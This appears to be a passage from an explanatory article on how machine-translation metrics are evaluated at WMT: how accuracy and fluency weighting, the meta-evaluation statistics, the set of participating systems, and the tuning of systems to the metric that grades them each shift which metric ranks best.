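The next table shows which ranking each metric followed when the two rankings disagreed, and how often the metric was right when they agreed. The figures are averages over the five tests. The Gemma 3 row uses a language model's log-perplexity as a metric, and CometKiwi XXL is a much larger version of CometKiwi.

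| Metric | Follows accuracy | Follows fluency | Right when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% | 22% | 92% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 72% | 28% | 84% |
| BLEU | 71% | 29% | 74% |
| chrF | 71% | 29% | 76% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 33% | 90% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 36% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Human MQM total | 86% | 14% | 100% |

Most metrics track accuracy more closely than fluency, and so does the overall human score, partly because the systems in these tests differed more in accuracy than in fluency. A metric that tracked both equally would therefore match the official human ranking less well, even if some users would prefer it.

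The positions of individual metrics are uncertain. MetricX-24 followed accuracy on 94 per cent of the disputed pairs in the 2023 English-to-German test but on only 42 per cent in 2024. The 2023 test had 17 disputed pairs, so a single pair changes the result by about 6 percentage points. The 66 possible pairs also overlap because they come from 12 systems, so one unusual system can account for many disagreements.

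Shayegh and colleagues also used a method that doesn't depend on disputed pairs of systems to measure how much each metric favors accuracy or fluency. They compared translations of the same source whose penalties differed only in accuracy or only in fluency, and calculated how much the metric's score changed per penalty point. MetricX-24's score changed about 1.5 times as much for an accuracy point as for a fluency point, and BLEU's about 1.6 times as much. Gemma 3's score changed about 2.7 times as much for a fluency point as for an accuracy point.

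### Is the disagreement only noise?

Defenders of single scores can reply that accuracy and fluency rank 67 to 74 per cent of system pairs in the same order, and that rating errors may explain many of the disagreements. If two systems are almost equally fluent, a few extra marks from one annotator can reverse their order. Random errors push the share of disagreements towards a half, so the true share may well be below the 26 to 33 per cent observed.

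However, noise can't easily explain all of the disagreement. Shayegh and colleagues trained two metrics on earlier annotations: AdequacyX on only accuracy errors, and FluencyX on only fluency errors. If every pair had one true order and the disagreements came only from rating errors, both metrics should tend to produce that order and match the human fluency ranking about equally often. Instead, FluencyX matched it on 78 per cent of the disputed pairs and AdequacyX on 35 per cent, and FluencyX was ahead by at least 26 percentage points in each of the five tests. Since the annotators' random errors in 2023 and 2024 can't have influenced metrics trained on earlier data, a good part of the disagreement must be real.

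How researchers sort the errors is another source of doubt. Flamich and colleagues, whose division Shayegh and colleagues adopted, count a term that doesn't suit its context as a fluency error in the German and Chinese data, but a "wrong term" as an accuracy error in the Spanish data. Lim and colleagues count all terminology errors under accuracy. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) leaves out the 2023 English-to-German ratings because annotators had filed many errors under "other". Without that test, the other four still show disagreement on 116 of 397 pairs, or 29 per cent.

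An evaluator can score accuracy and fluency separately and then average them into a single score. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model, used this method with an LLM judge. On 24,000 translated segments in ten languages, the average agreed slightly better with human ratings than a single overall judgement did, and the separate scores still showed which quality had changed.

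## Why does the winning metric change with the way metrics are tested?

WMT ranks metrics by how well they agree with human raters, so the title of "best metric" also depends on a single score. That score depends on whether the test compares single passages or whole systems, which statistic measures the agreement, and which translation systems take part. Changing any of these can produce a different winner from the same set of metrics.

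### Single passages and whole systems

Gemini 3.6 Flash led WMT's official 2026 results on both single passages and whole systems, but by no more than 0.004 over GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the figures in *Hy-MT3*. The order of lower-ranked metrics depended on which of the two was tested. COMET-22 did slightly better than chrF on single passages and worse on whole systems. GEMBA-poly, a judge that runs on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.510 on single passages, well below COMET-22, but 0.884 on whole systems, above COMET-22.

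The level of testing can also change which metric ranks first. The Tencent team ran its own judge, TransRubric, on Gemini 3.6 Flash for this test. TransRubric scored higher than the official Gemini entry on single passages (0.744 to 0.736) but lower on whole systems (0.920 to 0.924). Its overall lead comes from averaging the two scores, which gives 0.832 to 0.830.

The two levels disagreed far more in 2025. The table shows some of Lavie and colleagues' results for the 14 language pairs with references. Metrics with statistically similar results share a rank, so rank 18 means the eighteenth group. TASER-Ref is a judge that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and a reference translation.

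| Metric | System rank | System score | Segment rank | Segment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 0.849 | 18 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | 1 | 0.846 | 5 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 2 | 0.833 | 31 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 3 | 0.811 | 9 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | 4 | 0.791 | 1 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 4 | 0.789 | 2 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 6 | 0.770 | 6 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 9 | 0.709 | 8 | 0.539 |

On these results, a buyer comparing translation engines would have done best with GPT-4.1. YiSi-1 was the best at judging single passages, but it needs a reference translation, which a publisher rarely has for a new text. It therefore couldn't be used on the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai. On those pairs, GEMBA-v2, which runs on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, beat GPT-4.1 at both tasks.

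Averaging the two levels is still a choice about how much each one matters, because it gives them equal weight. On this average, YiSi-1 scores 0.674 and GPT-4.1 scores 0.669, but GPT-4.1 would score higher than YiSi-1 if the system level counted for more than about 54 per cent. TASER-Ref has the best average, 0.698, and would stay first with any system-level weight between about 14 and 95 per cent. So in this case TASER-Ref was a good compromise for nearly everyone who had references, although it didn't have the highest score at either level.

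### How a metric can do well at only one level

Suppose human raters score two systems, A and B, on five passages. The table gives the difference between A's and B's scores, first for the raters and then for two invented metrics.

| Passage | Human raters | Noisy metric | Biased metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −4 | +7 |
| 2 | −8 | +3 | −11 |
| 3 | +12 | +20 | +9 |
| 4 | −9 | −1 | −12 |
| 5 | +5 | −3 | +2 |
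| Average | +2 | +3 | −1 |

The noisy metric ranks the better translation first in only two of the five passages, but its errors roughly cancel out, so it ranks the better system first. The biased metric ranks the better translation first in all five passages, but it takes three points off A in each one, which is enough to put the wrong system first.

Random errors matter less in a longer test. If a metric's random errors follow a normal distribution, and its typical error on one passage is five times the true difference between two systems, it picks the better translation about 58 per cent of the time. Averaged over 100 passages, the typical error shrinks to half the true difference, and the metric picks the better system about 98 per cent of the time. Adding passages does not reduce a bias for or against one system.

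GPT-4.1's results would fit a judge with large random errors and little bias, but nobody has shown that this explains them. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore did so well, and they suggest several possible causes. The organisers had chosen source texts that were hard to translate. The passages were longer than in earlier years, so there were fewer of them in each language pair. There were also more language pairs, and translation quality varied more widely.

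The organisers also checked whether their system-level statistic was responsible by replacing it with plain pairwise accuracy. GPT-4.1 still scored 0.849, and YiSi-1 moved only from 0.791 to 0.795, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the system-level results. The more surprising result was at the segment level, which the check didn't cover. The organisers conclude that the result needs further analysis.

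Advice about which metrics to use has changed with these results. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) is subtitled "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". Three years later, BLEU was ahead of COMET-22, a neural metric, at both levels. The 2026 findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme on the website Machine Translate. A developer who switched metrics after each report would have struggled to compare this year's system with last year's.

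### Soft pairwise accuracy

The system-level scores above are soft pairwise accuracies. Plain pairwise accuracy marks a metric's ranking of each pair of systems as right or wrong, even if the human raters could hardly tell the two apart. Soft pairwise accuracy instead compares how confidently each pair can be ranked from the human ratings and from the metric's scores.

To measure how sure the raters are that A is better than B, the tester takes their scores for both systems on every passage and tosses a coin for each passage to decide whether to swap the two scores. The tester then recalculates the difference between the systems' averages. After many rounds of this (WMT uses 1,000), the p-value is the share of rounds in which A's lead was at least as large as in the original scores. A value near 0 means that A is clearly better, a value near 1 means that B is, and a value near 0.5 means that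 the scores don't show which is better.

The tester repeats the procedure with the metric's scores and compares the two p-values. If pₕ is the p-value from the human scores and pₘ the one from the metric's scores, then

SPA = (1 / |P|) × Σ (1 − |pₕ − pₘ|)

where the sum again runs over every pair of systems in the set P. The next table compares the credit a metric gets under the two statistics for four invented pairs.

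| Situation | pₕ | pₘ | Plain credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are sure that A is better | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Neither is sure, and they lean opposite ways | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both lean towards A, but only the metric is sure | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| They are sure of opposite things | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Soft pairwise accuracy hardly penalises a metric for ranking two nearly tied systems in the wrong order, but it does penalise a metric whose scores clearly separate two systems when the raters' scores do not. It also distinguishes between metrics more finely than plain pairwise accuracy, sorting them into 20 groups rather than 10 at the system level in 2025.

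In each round, it averages the scores of single passages. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge that this is incorrect for BLEU and chrF, which don't calculate a system's score as an average over passages. The p-values also depend on the size of the test. With more passages, the human raters' preferences usually become clearer, so a metric can gain or lose credit even though neither the systems nor the metric has changed.

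The choice between plain and soft pairwise accuracy can decide which metric comes first. Shayegh and colleagues tested 13 metrics with both statistics, averaging over the same five sets of MQM ratings. CometKiwi XXL came first by plain pairwise accuracy, with 0.889, but fifth by soft pairwise accuracy. The reference-free version of AdequacyX, which was third by the plain statistic with 0.885, came first by the soft one. The gaps between the scores are small, which a ranking doesn't show.

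### Ties between translations

Human scores rarely tie between whole systems but often tie between translations of one passage. If human raters find no errors in two translations, both get an MQM penalty of 0, while COMET might give them 0.871 and 0.869. A metric shouldn't lose credit for a difference of 0.002.

WMT's segment-level statistic in 2024 and 2025 handled this by counting ties as possible right answers:

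accuracy = (pairs in the right order + ties that the metric also treats as ties) / all pairs

Tie calibration then sets how close two of a metric's scores must be to count as a tie. The tester tries different thresholds and keeps the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy. Suppose the human scores for four translations of a passage are 90, 90, 70 and 50, and the metric's scores are 88, 86, 75 and 77. Without a threshold, the metric gets four of the six pairs right. It misses the tie between the first two translations and puts the last two in the wrong order. If differences of up to 2 points count as ties, the metric also gets the first two translations right, and its accuracy rises from 4/6 to 5/6. The last two also become a tie, which is still wrong. A threshold of 9 would turn a correctly ordered pair into a false tie, so the best threshold is lower.

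This procedure can make a weak metric look better than it is. A metric that gave every translation of a passage the same score would be right about every pair that the human raters had tied. In Dilanni and Deutsch's results, two such metrics had an accuracy of 0.429 on WMT's 2024 English-to-German test. BLEU and chrF both had 0.431, barely better than calling every pair a tie, and the best metric reached only 0.542.

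The share of human ties can change from year to year. In 2025, sentinel-src, which uses only the source text and so gives all its translations the same score, had an average segment-level accuracy of 0.193. The raters must therefore have tied roughly 19 per cent of the pairs. Most of the 2025 ratings were ESA scores from 0 to 100 for long passages, where exact ties are less likely than between the MQM totals of short passages. A metric that predicted ties well would therefore have had a greater advantage in the 2024 test, which may be one reason the order of the metrics changed.

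One 2025 result also suggests a technical problem. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was 0.176, lower than that of sentinel-src. Tie calibration should prevent this, because a high enough threshold turns every pair into a tie and gives any metric at least the accuracy of sentinel-src. Perhaps some of the model's scores were missing. If the same happened to other LLM judges, their segment-level results may understate how well they judge passages.

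### Metrics that ought to do badly

Sentinel-src is one of the sentinel metrics, which researchers include to check the test itself. Each lacks information needed to judge a translation. Sentinel-ref sees only the reference, and sentinel-cand sees only the translation. Their developers trained them on human ratings, so they can learn, for instance, that difficult sources tend to get bad translations. If a sentinel ranks above real metrics, the test is rewarding something other than the ability to compare a translation with its source.

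The clearest case is pooling, where the tester puts every score from the whole test set into one list and calculates the Pearson correlation between the metric's scores and the human ones. This compares translations of different sources, so a metric can do well just by predicting which sources are hard to translate. On the 2024 English-to-German test, sentinel-src came 13th of 26 metrics by this measure, ahead of CometKiwi and BERTScore, although its input never included the translations.

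A tester can avoid this by calculating a separate correlation for each passage and averaging the results. But each correlation then uses only about 20 or 30 scores, and one small error can dominate it. If all the translations of a passage are perfect except one with a misplaced comma, that comma accounts for all the variation in the human scores, and a metric that misses it gets no credit for the passage.

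The table shows how Dilanni and Deutsch's four segment-level statistics rank seven of the 26 metrics on that test. MetaMetrics combines several metrics, and pairwise difference correlation is the statistic they propose.

| Metric | All passages pooled | Separate correlations | Accuracy with ties | Pairwise difference correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| XCOMET | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
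| COMET-22 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| CometKiwi | 16 | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| chrF | 25 | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Sentinel-cand | 10 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentinel-src | 13 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Every column uses the same translations, human ratings and metric scores, but MetaMetrics ranks first under two statistics and XCOMET under the other two. COMET-22 ranges from fourth to eleventh.

Accuracy with ties puts sentinel-cand sixth, although it can't check whether a translation matches its source. Similarly, in 2025 sentinel-cand scored 0.494 at the segment level, higher than 26 of the other 44 metrics in Lavie and colleagues' summary, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, although they describe the sentinels' ranks as low throughout. A sentinel that reads the translation can legitimately earn some credit, because clumsy or garbled text is a real fault. But it can't detect that "I don't speak Spanish!" is a wrong translation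 of "Non parliamo italiano", and a test that ranks it above more than half of the metrics is a doubtful guide to which metrics detect such errors.

### Pairwise difference correlation

Dilanni and Deutsch's statistic compares only translations of the same passage, as accuracy with ties does, but takes the size of each difference into account. The tester calculates the difference between the two human scores for every pair, and the difference between the two metric scores. The differences from all passages then go into one correlation. Each pair enters twice, once in each direction, so that the result doesn't depend on which translation comes first. The average difference is therefore zero, and the correlation simplifies to

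PDP = Σ dₘdₕ / √(Σ dₘ² × Σ dₕ²)

where dₘ is the metric's difference and dₕ the human one. Pairs with large differences dominate these sums. In the next example, one translation in the first pair has a serious error, and the other two pairs differ only in trivial ways.

| Pair | Human difference | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
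| Pairwise difference correlation | | 0.99 | −0.52 |

Counting correct pairs favours metric Y, which missed the serious error. The correlation strongly favours metric X, which found it.

To see the effect on real data, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each type of MQM error, which detected every error of that type and no others. They then compared each statistic's ranking of these metrics with the average penalty for each type of error and the number of errors of that type. The rankings from pairwise difference correlation had a correlation of 0.74 with the average penalty and 0.40 with the number of errors. For accuracy with ties, the figures were 0.30 and 0.66. So pairwise difference correlation favours metrics that catch serious errors, while accuracy with ties favours those that catch common ones.

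Dilanni and Deutsch further support their statistic, pairwise difference correlation, with repeat human annotations of the same translations. We would expect a second expert to agree with the first better than any automatic metric does. On the 2023 English-to-German test, pairwise difference correlation ranked the two extra rounds of human annotation first and second, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth.

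Dilanni and Deutsch also damaged the human scores on purpose to see how quickly each statistic's value fell. Pairwise difference correlation was among the most robust to random errors and to a bias for or against one system, but it was more sensitive than accuracy with ties to a single extreme score. They consider this less of a problem, because a tester can find an extreme score by looking at the data, whereas random errors are everywhere. Pairwise difference correlation also assumes that all raters spread their scores equally widely. A rater who uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 has more influence on the result than one who stays between 60 and 90.

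The argument for the statistic depends partly on a judgement about what matters in a translation. Dilanni and Deutsch believe that a good test should rank metrics that focus on accuracy above those that focus on fluency, and they expect sentinel-cand to detect mainly faults of fluency and style. Someone who agrees will count sentinel-cand's fall from sixth to 16th place as an improvement. A publisher of novels might prefer a test that gives metrics more credit for noticing many small faults of style. Anyone scoring translations has to decide how many clumsy phrases equal one wrong name, and so does anyone choosing a statistic to score the metrics.

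WMT adopted pairwise difference correlation for its 2026 segment-level results, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. BERTScore was slightly ahead of COMET-22 at the segment level in 2025, by 0.553 to 0.539, and far behind it in 2026. But WMT also changed the rating protocol and the way it obtained references, and only four of the eight priority language pairs in the 2026 results had been part of the 2025 comparison. Any of these changes could have caused BERTScore's fall and part of the LLM judges' rise to first place.

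### Which translation systems take part

The choice of translation systems also affects which metric wins. A total MQM penalty is essentially the sum of an accuracy penalty and a fluency penalty, and the two often rank systems differently. The next table shows two invented tests with three systems each.

| Test | System | Accuracy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
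| 1 | B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | C | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | E | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | F | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In test 1, a metric that measures only accuracy orders all three pairs the same way as the total, and a metric that measures only fluency orders none of them that way. In test 2, the results are reversed. Each metric measures its own quality perfectly in both tests. The winner changes because the systems differ more in accuracy in test 1 and more in fluency in test 2.

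The same holds in general. Let x be the standard deviation of the systems' accuracy penalties, y that of their fluency penalties and z that of their totals, and let ρ be the correlation between accuracy and fluency. Then

correlation of total with accuracy − correlation of total with fluency = (x − y)(1 − ρ) / z

Unless accuracy and fluency are perfectly correlated, the total follows whichever of them varies more between the systems.

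Accuracy varied more between systems than fluency did in all five sets of ratings that Shayegh and colleagues studied. Its variance averaged 0.36, compared with 0.12 for fluency. Ranking the systems by accuracy alone therefore put 96 per cent of pairs in the same order as the full ranking did, while ranking them by fluency alone did so for 76 per cent. The imbalance was smallest for English to German in 2024, where the figures were 88 and 85 per cent.

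Shayegh and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the higher variance of accuracy. Experts may penalise accuracy errors more heavily because they consider them worse, and a test should arguably respect that judgement. The organisers may also happen to have picked systems that differ greatly in accuracy and little in fluency, which has nothing to do with the merits of a metric.

To reduce the effect of the selection, the researchers created artificial systems from the existing translations. For every passage, the first artificial system takes the most accurate translation that any real system produced, the second takes the next most accurate, and so on, so that the systems differ as much as possible in accuracy. The researchers created a second group in the same way, but sorted the translations by fluency. When both groups replaced the real systems, CometKiwi XXL fell from first place to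 seventh by plain pairwise accuracy. The researchers' own version of MetricX, which treats accuracy and fluency more evenly, rose from seventh to third.

The experiment doesn't fully support the idea that balanced metrics win balanced tests. AdequacyX, the metric trained only on accuracy errors, won the new test after coming fourth with the real systems. One reason may be that the new test still favoured accuracy. Ranking its systems by accuracy alone reproduced 84 per cent of the orders in the full ranking, compared with 59 per cent for fluency alone.

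### Choosing the balance

Shayegh and Kazemi object that no real system behaves like these artificial ones. A system that always gets the third-best translation has unusually even quality, which distorts the p-values in soft pairwise accuracy. They also argue that an imbalance isn't always a fault. If real systems do differ more in accuracy than in fluency, a realistic test should reflect this. Nobody knows how all real systems differ, so they propose to let the tester choose the balance instead of trying to correct it. They express it as

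β = variance of accuracy / (variance of accuracy + variance of fluency)

where each variance is between systems. In the invented tests, β is 0.8 for test 1 and 0.2 for test 2. The next table gives β for 11 real sets of MQM ratings. The last column shows how stable the ranking of metrics is when the tester leaves out one system. It gives Kendall's τ between the rankings that result from leaving out different systems, where 1 means that they are identical.

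| Test | Systems | β | Stability (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news 2021 | 13 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| English–German TED talks 2021 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Chinese–English TED talks 2021 | 13 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Chinese–English news 2021 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| English–German 2022 | 13 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Chinese–English 2022 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Hebrew–English 2023 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
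| English–German 2024 | 16 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 13 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Japanese–Chinese 2024 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Fluency varied more than accuracy in three of the four tests from 2021, so a metric that leans towards fluency would have had an advantage in those three and lost it from 2022 on. The exact values are less certain than they look, because for Japanese to Chinese, the variances that Shayegh and colleagues give would make β about 0.80 instead of nearly 1. The two papers must have calculated the systems' scores differently.

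To change β, the tester gives some systems more weight than others. Suppose three systems have accuracy and fluency penalties of (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 3). With equal weights, β is 0.8, mostly because of the second system's poor accuracy. Weights of about 46, 7 and 47 per cent lower β to 0.5. Many other sets of weights would also give 0.5, and Shayegh and Kazemi choose the one closest to equal weights by minimising the sum of the squared weights. In soft pairwise accuracy, each pair of systems then counts in proportion to the product of the two systems' weights.

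A drawback of weighting is that the test relies on fewer systems. Shayegh and Kazemi measure this by the effective number of systems, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it falls from 3 to about 2.3. Weighting also can't achieve some targets, because it can't make up for systems that the organisers didn't include. In test 1 above, every pair of systems differs twice as much in accuracy as in fluency, so β is 0.8 with any weights.

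To check that β worked as intended, the researchers made copies of real metrics and shifted them towards accuracy or fluency by a known amount. They then tried about 3.5 million random weightings on each test and grouped them by β and the effective number of systems. In 99.1 per cent of comparisons between neighbouring groups, the group with the higher β more strongly favoured the copies shifted towards accuracy.

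They then varied β on two of the real tests and compared several versions of MetricX and XCOMET. On the 2023 Chinese-to-English test, the metrics repeatedly swapped ranks as β changed, even though the effective number of systems never fell below 14 out of 15, so the weights stayed close to equal. On the 2024 English-to-German test, the ranking hardly changed. Shayegh and Kazemi chose these two tests as the clearest examples of the two possible outcomes, so the results don't indicate how common either outcome is.

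A tester can't copy a value of β from one test to another, because the same value can favour accuracy more strongly in one test than in another. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest writing a few pairs of translations, with one slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, and choosing the one in each pair that better suits the purpose. The tester then adjusts β until the test favours metrics that give the chosen translations higher scores. A company that translates contracts and one that translates advertisements would probably choose different values of β, and might therefore choose different metrics.

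But controlling the balance doesn't make the rankings stable. At the lowest τ in the table, 0.67, leaving out a different system reverses the order of about 17 per cent of the pairs of metrics, and at the highest, 0.89, it reverses about 6 per cent. Shayegh and Kazemi expected changes in β to cause some of this instability, since every omission changes the variances a little. But when they reweighted the remaining systems to keep β fixed, the rankings were still unstable. Systems must differ in other ways that help some metrics and hurt others, and the researchers have not yet identified which of these differences matter most.

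## What happens when a system is tuned to the metric that grades it?

Some developers use a metric to build their translation systems. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to build a system and to evaluate it. The system's score on that metric can then rise much faster than the quality of its translations.

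### How a metric gets into a system

Developers can use a metric to filter training data. Collections of translated sentences contain many bad translations, so a developer may score every sentence pair with a reference-free metric and train only on the highest-scoring pairs. A metric can also serve as a reward during training. The system translates a passage, the metric scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring translations more likely.

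A system can also use the metric to choose among finished translations. In quality-estimation reranking, the system writes several candidate translations of a passage, scores each one with a reference-free metric, and outputs the one with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Amrhein and Sennrich used to expose COMET's weakness with numbers, does the same job with a metric that needs a reference. The other candidates stand in for the reference, and the best average score wins. Here are three candidates for "Non parliamo italiano", with invented scores:

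| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: We don't speak Italian | – | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |
| B: We do not speak Italian | 95 | – | 55 | 75 |
| C: I don't speak Spanish | 60 | 55 | – | 57.5 |

The system outputs A. A mistake that only one candidate contains usually loses, while a mistake that most of them share will probably survive.

Developers have good reason to do all this. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations chosen this way to those from simpler methods. Eleven of the 36 teams in WMT's 2025 competition reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding.

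### Why the score outruns the quality

Choosing outputs by their score on a metric removes errors that the metric penalizes, so a larger share of the remaining errors are ones it misses. The output can even get worse, because a candidate with a wrong number can score highest if the metric barely penalizes wrong numbers.

When a system is tuned to a metric, the errors that the metric rewards spread fastest. COMET-QE, for example, usually scored a translation higher when its final full stop was missing. If 5 per cent of a system's candidate translations lack the full stop, and one of these always gets the highest score when there is one, the error becomes far more common in the output. With 20 independent candidates per sentence, the chance that at least one lacks the full stop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, so about 64 per cent of the chosen translations would lack it.

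Training on a reward can go further, because the system may learn to write things it would almost never have written before. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems trained to maximize BLEURT scores produced absurd translations that scored highly. Flamich and colleagues note that tuning too closely to an accuracy metric can make a system's language less natural.

### Unbabel's system in 2024

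In WMT's 2024 competition, Unbabel's system, Tower, chose its translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET. It ranked first in the automatic evaluation in all 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human raters put it in the leading group of machine systems in eight pairs, compared with nine for the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

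Even eight is a generous count, since a leading group can be large. The eight include English to Japanese, where Tower ranked seventh of 13 entries. In English to Spanish, which isn't among the eight, the raters gave Tower 88.9 out of 100 and the best machine system 93.4.

The organisers suggest that Tower did so well in the automatic ranking because the ranking also used COMET. Pombal and colleagues, who work at Unbabel, specify that it combined MetricX-XL with CometKiwi-XL, a relative of COMET. Tower was still the best system that any participating team submitted, but its automatic scores exaggerated how good it was.

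### Automatic and human rankings in 2025

The next year, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding, and said that the human ranking would replace it. For most language pairs they averaged five scores, from CometKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and two LLM judges. They had included the judges partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had trained their systems on the same judging method, GEMBA.

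One of those systems was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters that came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that its training rewards were GEMBA and a larger version of XCOMET-XL. The table compares its ranks with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall with human raters. A range means the ratings don't clearly separate the systems within it. The human ranks count the human translation as an entry.

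| English to | Shy, automatic | Shy, human | Gemini, automatic | Gemini, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 2 | 2 |
| Korean | 1 | 1–3 | 2 | 1–3 |

Shy's lead disappears in Japanese and Estonian, but the raters also put it in the top group for Korean. It was the best of the small, open systems in 10 language pairs, so training on metrics hadn't ruined it.

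The separate scores for Estonian show where the automatic ranking went wrong. Wenyiil and Laniqo both used minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation.

| System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.700 | 0.590 | 90.7 | 78.8 |
| Wenyiil | 0.708 | 0.599 | 86.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 87.9 | 72.2 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.720 | 0.628 | 87.8 | 70.3 |
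| Laniqo | 0.711 | 0.602 | 68.1 | 48.6 |

Both trained metrics ranked Laniqo second of these five, ahead of Gemini, although the human raters scored it 30 points lower than Gemini. The GPT-4.1 judge ranked Gemini first and Laniqo far behind. But Wenyiil used the same general methods as Laniqo and did well with the raters, so those methods alone can't explain Laniqo's low human score.

Egyptian Arabic has the most dramatic gap between automatic and human scores, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of tuning. Shy ranked first in the automatic evaluation, while human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100. The low score may come from writing in the wrong dialect, which a system can do without being tuned to a metric.

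The automatic ranking also determined which systems the human raters would see. WMT could afford human ratings for only about 18 systems per language pair. It chose the eight small, open systems with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places in order of score. For the systems left out, the automatic rank became the official result. A system tuned to a metric could therefore take a place in the human evaluation from a better system that wasn't.

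### Leaving out the tuned systems

Metric-tuned systems can also make a metric look worse in tests, because it overrates them compared with human raters. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated their 2025 system-level test with only translation systems unlikely to have been tuned to metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

In the rerun, COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's fell only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.786. chrF's surprising lead over COMET-22 therefore shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. One would expect this if developers had been tuning to COMET and not to chrF.

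However, leaving out systems also changes the set of comparisons, which alone can help one metric and hurt another. Sentinel-cand, which scores the translation alone, gained the most of any metric (0.112), though developers have little reason to tune a system to it. Perhaps it favors some of the same translations as COMET-22, since both start from the same language model and were trained on WMT ratings, or perhaps the remaining systems were easier to rank by fluency alone. Command R7B, a small model used as a judge, lost 0.090, and tuning doesn't obviously explain that either. Removing the same number of untuned systems, with a similar spread of quality, would show how much of COMET-22's gain came from changing the set of comparisons.

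### Changing only the metric

Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the metric that influenced the system. In their first experiment, they trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2B, to translate. Each copy learned from 80,000 examples chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by one of three reference-free metrics. The table gives the results for English to Chinese, where lower is better for MetricX.

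| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Filtering seems to have helped, since nearly every score beats random selection. But each of the three metrics gives its best score to the model trained on data selected by that same metric, so a developer can't use them to find out which filter works best.

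The second experiment used a version of Tower with 7 billion parameters. The model generated 20 candidates for each sentence, and minimum Bayes risk decoding with a metric was used to select one. The first row shows results for the same model without this selection step.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
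| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

Translations chosen using COMET score 1.16 points higher on COMET. For systems not tuned to COMET, a gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90 per cent of the time. But the BLEURT score falls slightly, and the chrF score falls a lot. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF also penalizes good paraphrases.

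LLM judges had the same effect. When Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate text, chose the Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

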